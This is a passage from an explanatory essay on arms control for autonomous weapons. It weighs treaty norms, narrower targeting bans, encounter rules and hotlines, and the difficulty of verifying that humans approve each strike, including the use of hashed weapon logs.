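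Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Common Dreams that such a treaty could still work. She pointed to the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, in which other states created norms "that major military powers eventually abide by". A norm makes it less attractive for a government to remove humans when others do not, because it may lose allies, customers for its weapons or access to foreign bases. If those losses are large enough, the prisoner's dilemma becomes the game in which trust can work.

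The mine ban also shows the limits of such norms. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave it because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined. They had accepted the ban while war seemed unlikely. Members of a ban on autonomous weapons might also leave if they began to think that obeying it could make them lose a war.

### Rules that give up less

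Narrower rules are easier to keep because governments give up less under them. The Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, as well as any whose effects nobody can adequately predict. The ban on targeting people would rarely slow a military much, and it would not restrict missile defence. In the model, a country would therefore gain little by being the only one to break the rule, so moderate trust would be enough to keep it.

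Limits by place work similarly. Two navies might accept automatic fire within ten kilometres of a warship but forbid armed drones to search for targets over towns or along air routes. Attackers could exploit a fixed boundary by staying just outside it, and a country losing a war for its cities would be tempted to ignore the rule. Countries would be most likely to obey the limits in areas that mattered little to the outcome of the war, where the limits would also prevent the least harm.

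Hotlines let officials talk after something has gone wrong. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese statement gave few details. A call could not have stopped the imaginary fight between Blue's and Red's boats in time, but one within the next hour might have kept the fighting from spreading, particularly if Blue could explain that its boat's engine had failed.

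A hotline is useful only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Governments may avoid talking because they are angry, because they don't yet know what happened, or because silence puts pressure on the other side.

Rules for encounters could prevent the fight instead of containing it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 that their warships would keep clear of each other and would not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships. Horowitz and Scharre have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. At the shoal, such an agreement might forbid boats from using targeting radar on a foreign boat that broadcasts a distress signal, and require a visible warning and a one-minute wait before any boat jams another.

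Red might worry that Blue would fake a breakdown to get its boats close, so the agreement could protect only one drifting boat at a time and leave Red free to defend itself against five. This would break the chain of automatic responses where an accident is most likely to start it, though it would not remove the danger.

Another advantage of encounter rules is that each side can see whether the other obeys them. Red's receivers can record when a targeting radar locked on, and its cameras can show how close a boat came, so Red can check compliance without knowing whether a person or a program was steering.

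### Checking whether a person is in the loop

A promise to keep humans in combat decisions is much harder to check. Inspectors can count missile silos from space, but a drone that needs a pilot's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, because the difference can be a few lines of software. On an Aegis ship, the same crew can switch the same equipment from manual to automatic firing in seconds, so an inspector who saw it in manual mode one day couldn't tell which mode it would be in the next.

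A weapon's reaction time can expose a violation of a rule requiring human approval, but it can't confirm compliance. If a gun fires a tenth of a second after a target appears, no person approved that shot. If it fires after ten seconds, an officer may have thought about it, or a programmer may have added a delay. An enemy could learn more by jamming every radio link and watching whether the drones still found new targets, but usually only during a war.

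Rivals face each other year after year, so each can answer a breach by removing its own humans from combat decisions. The simple model leaves out this restraint, which hidden cheating also weakens. Suppose each side gets the payoffs in the first table every year, and each government values next year's result at 90% of this year's. A cheater gets 4 instead of 3 until the other side finds out, and then both get 2 for good. Cheating then leaves a government worse off overall if its rival discovers it within six years, but better off if the secret lasts for seven. A short war could end the rivalry before any punishment arrived, which would make cheating more tempting.

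Access to the software would help inspectors check compliance, but few armed forces would grant it, because a rival who could read an air-defence system's code would learn how to deceive it. Even an honest inspection would be out of date after the next software update.

Two rival navies could still make it possible to investigate incidents. Each weapon would keep a log of what it detected, what it recommended and when an officer pressed a button. Every day, each navy would compute a short code, called a cryptographic hash, from the log and send it to the other. The code reveals nothing useful about the log's contents, but it changes if anyone alters even one entry. After a disputed attack, a navy could release that day's log, and its rival could recompute the code to check that nobody had changed the log since the code was sent.

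The code would not prove that the log was accurate when the weapon created it. A dishonest navy could record approvals that no officer had given. Even a genuine entry would show only that someone had pressed the button, not whether he had read the screen first.
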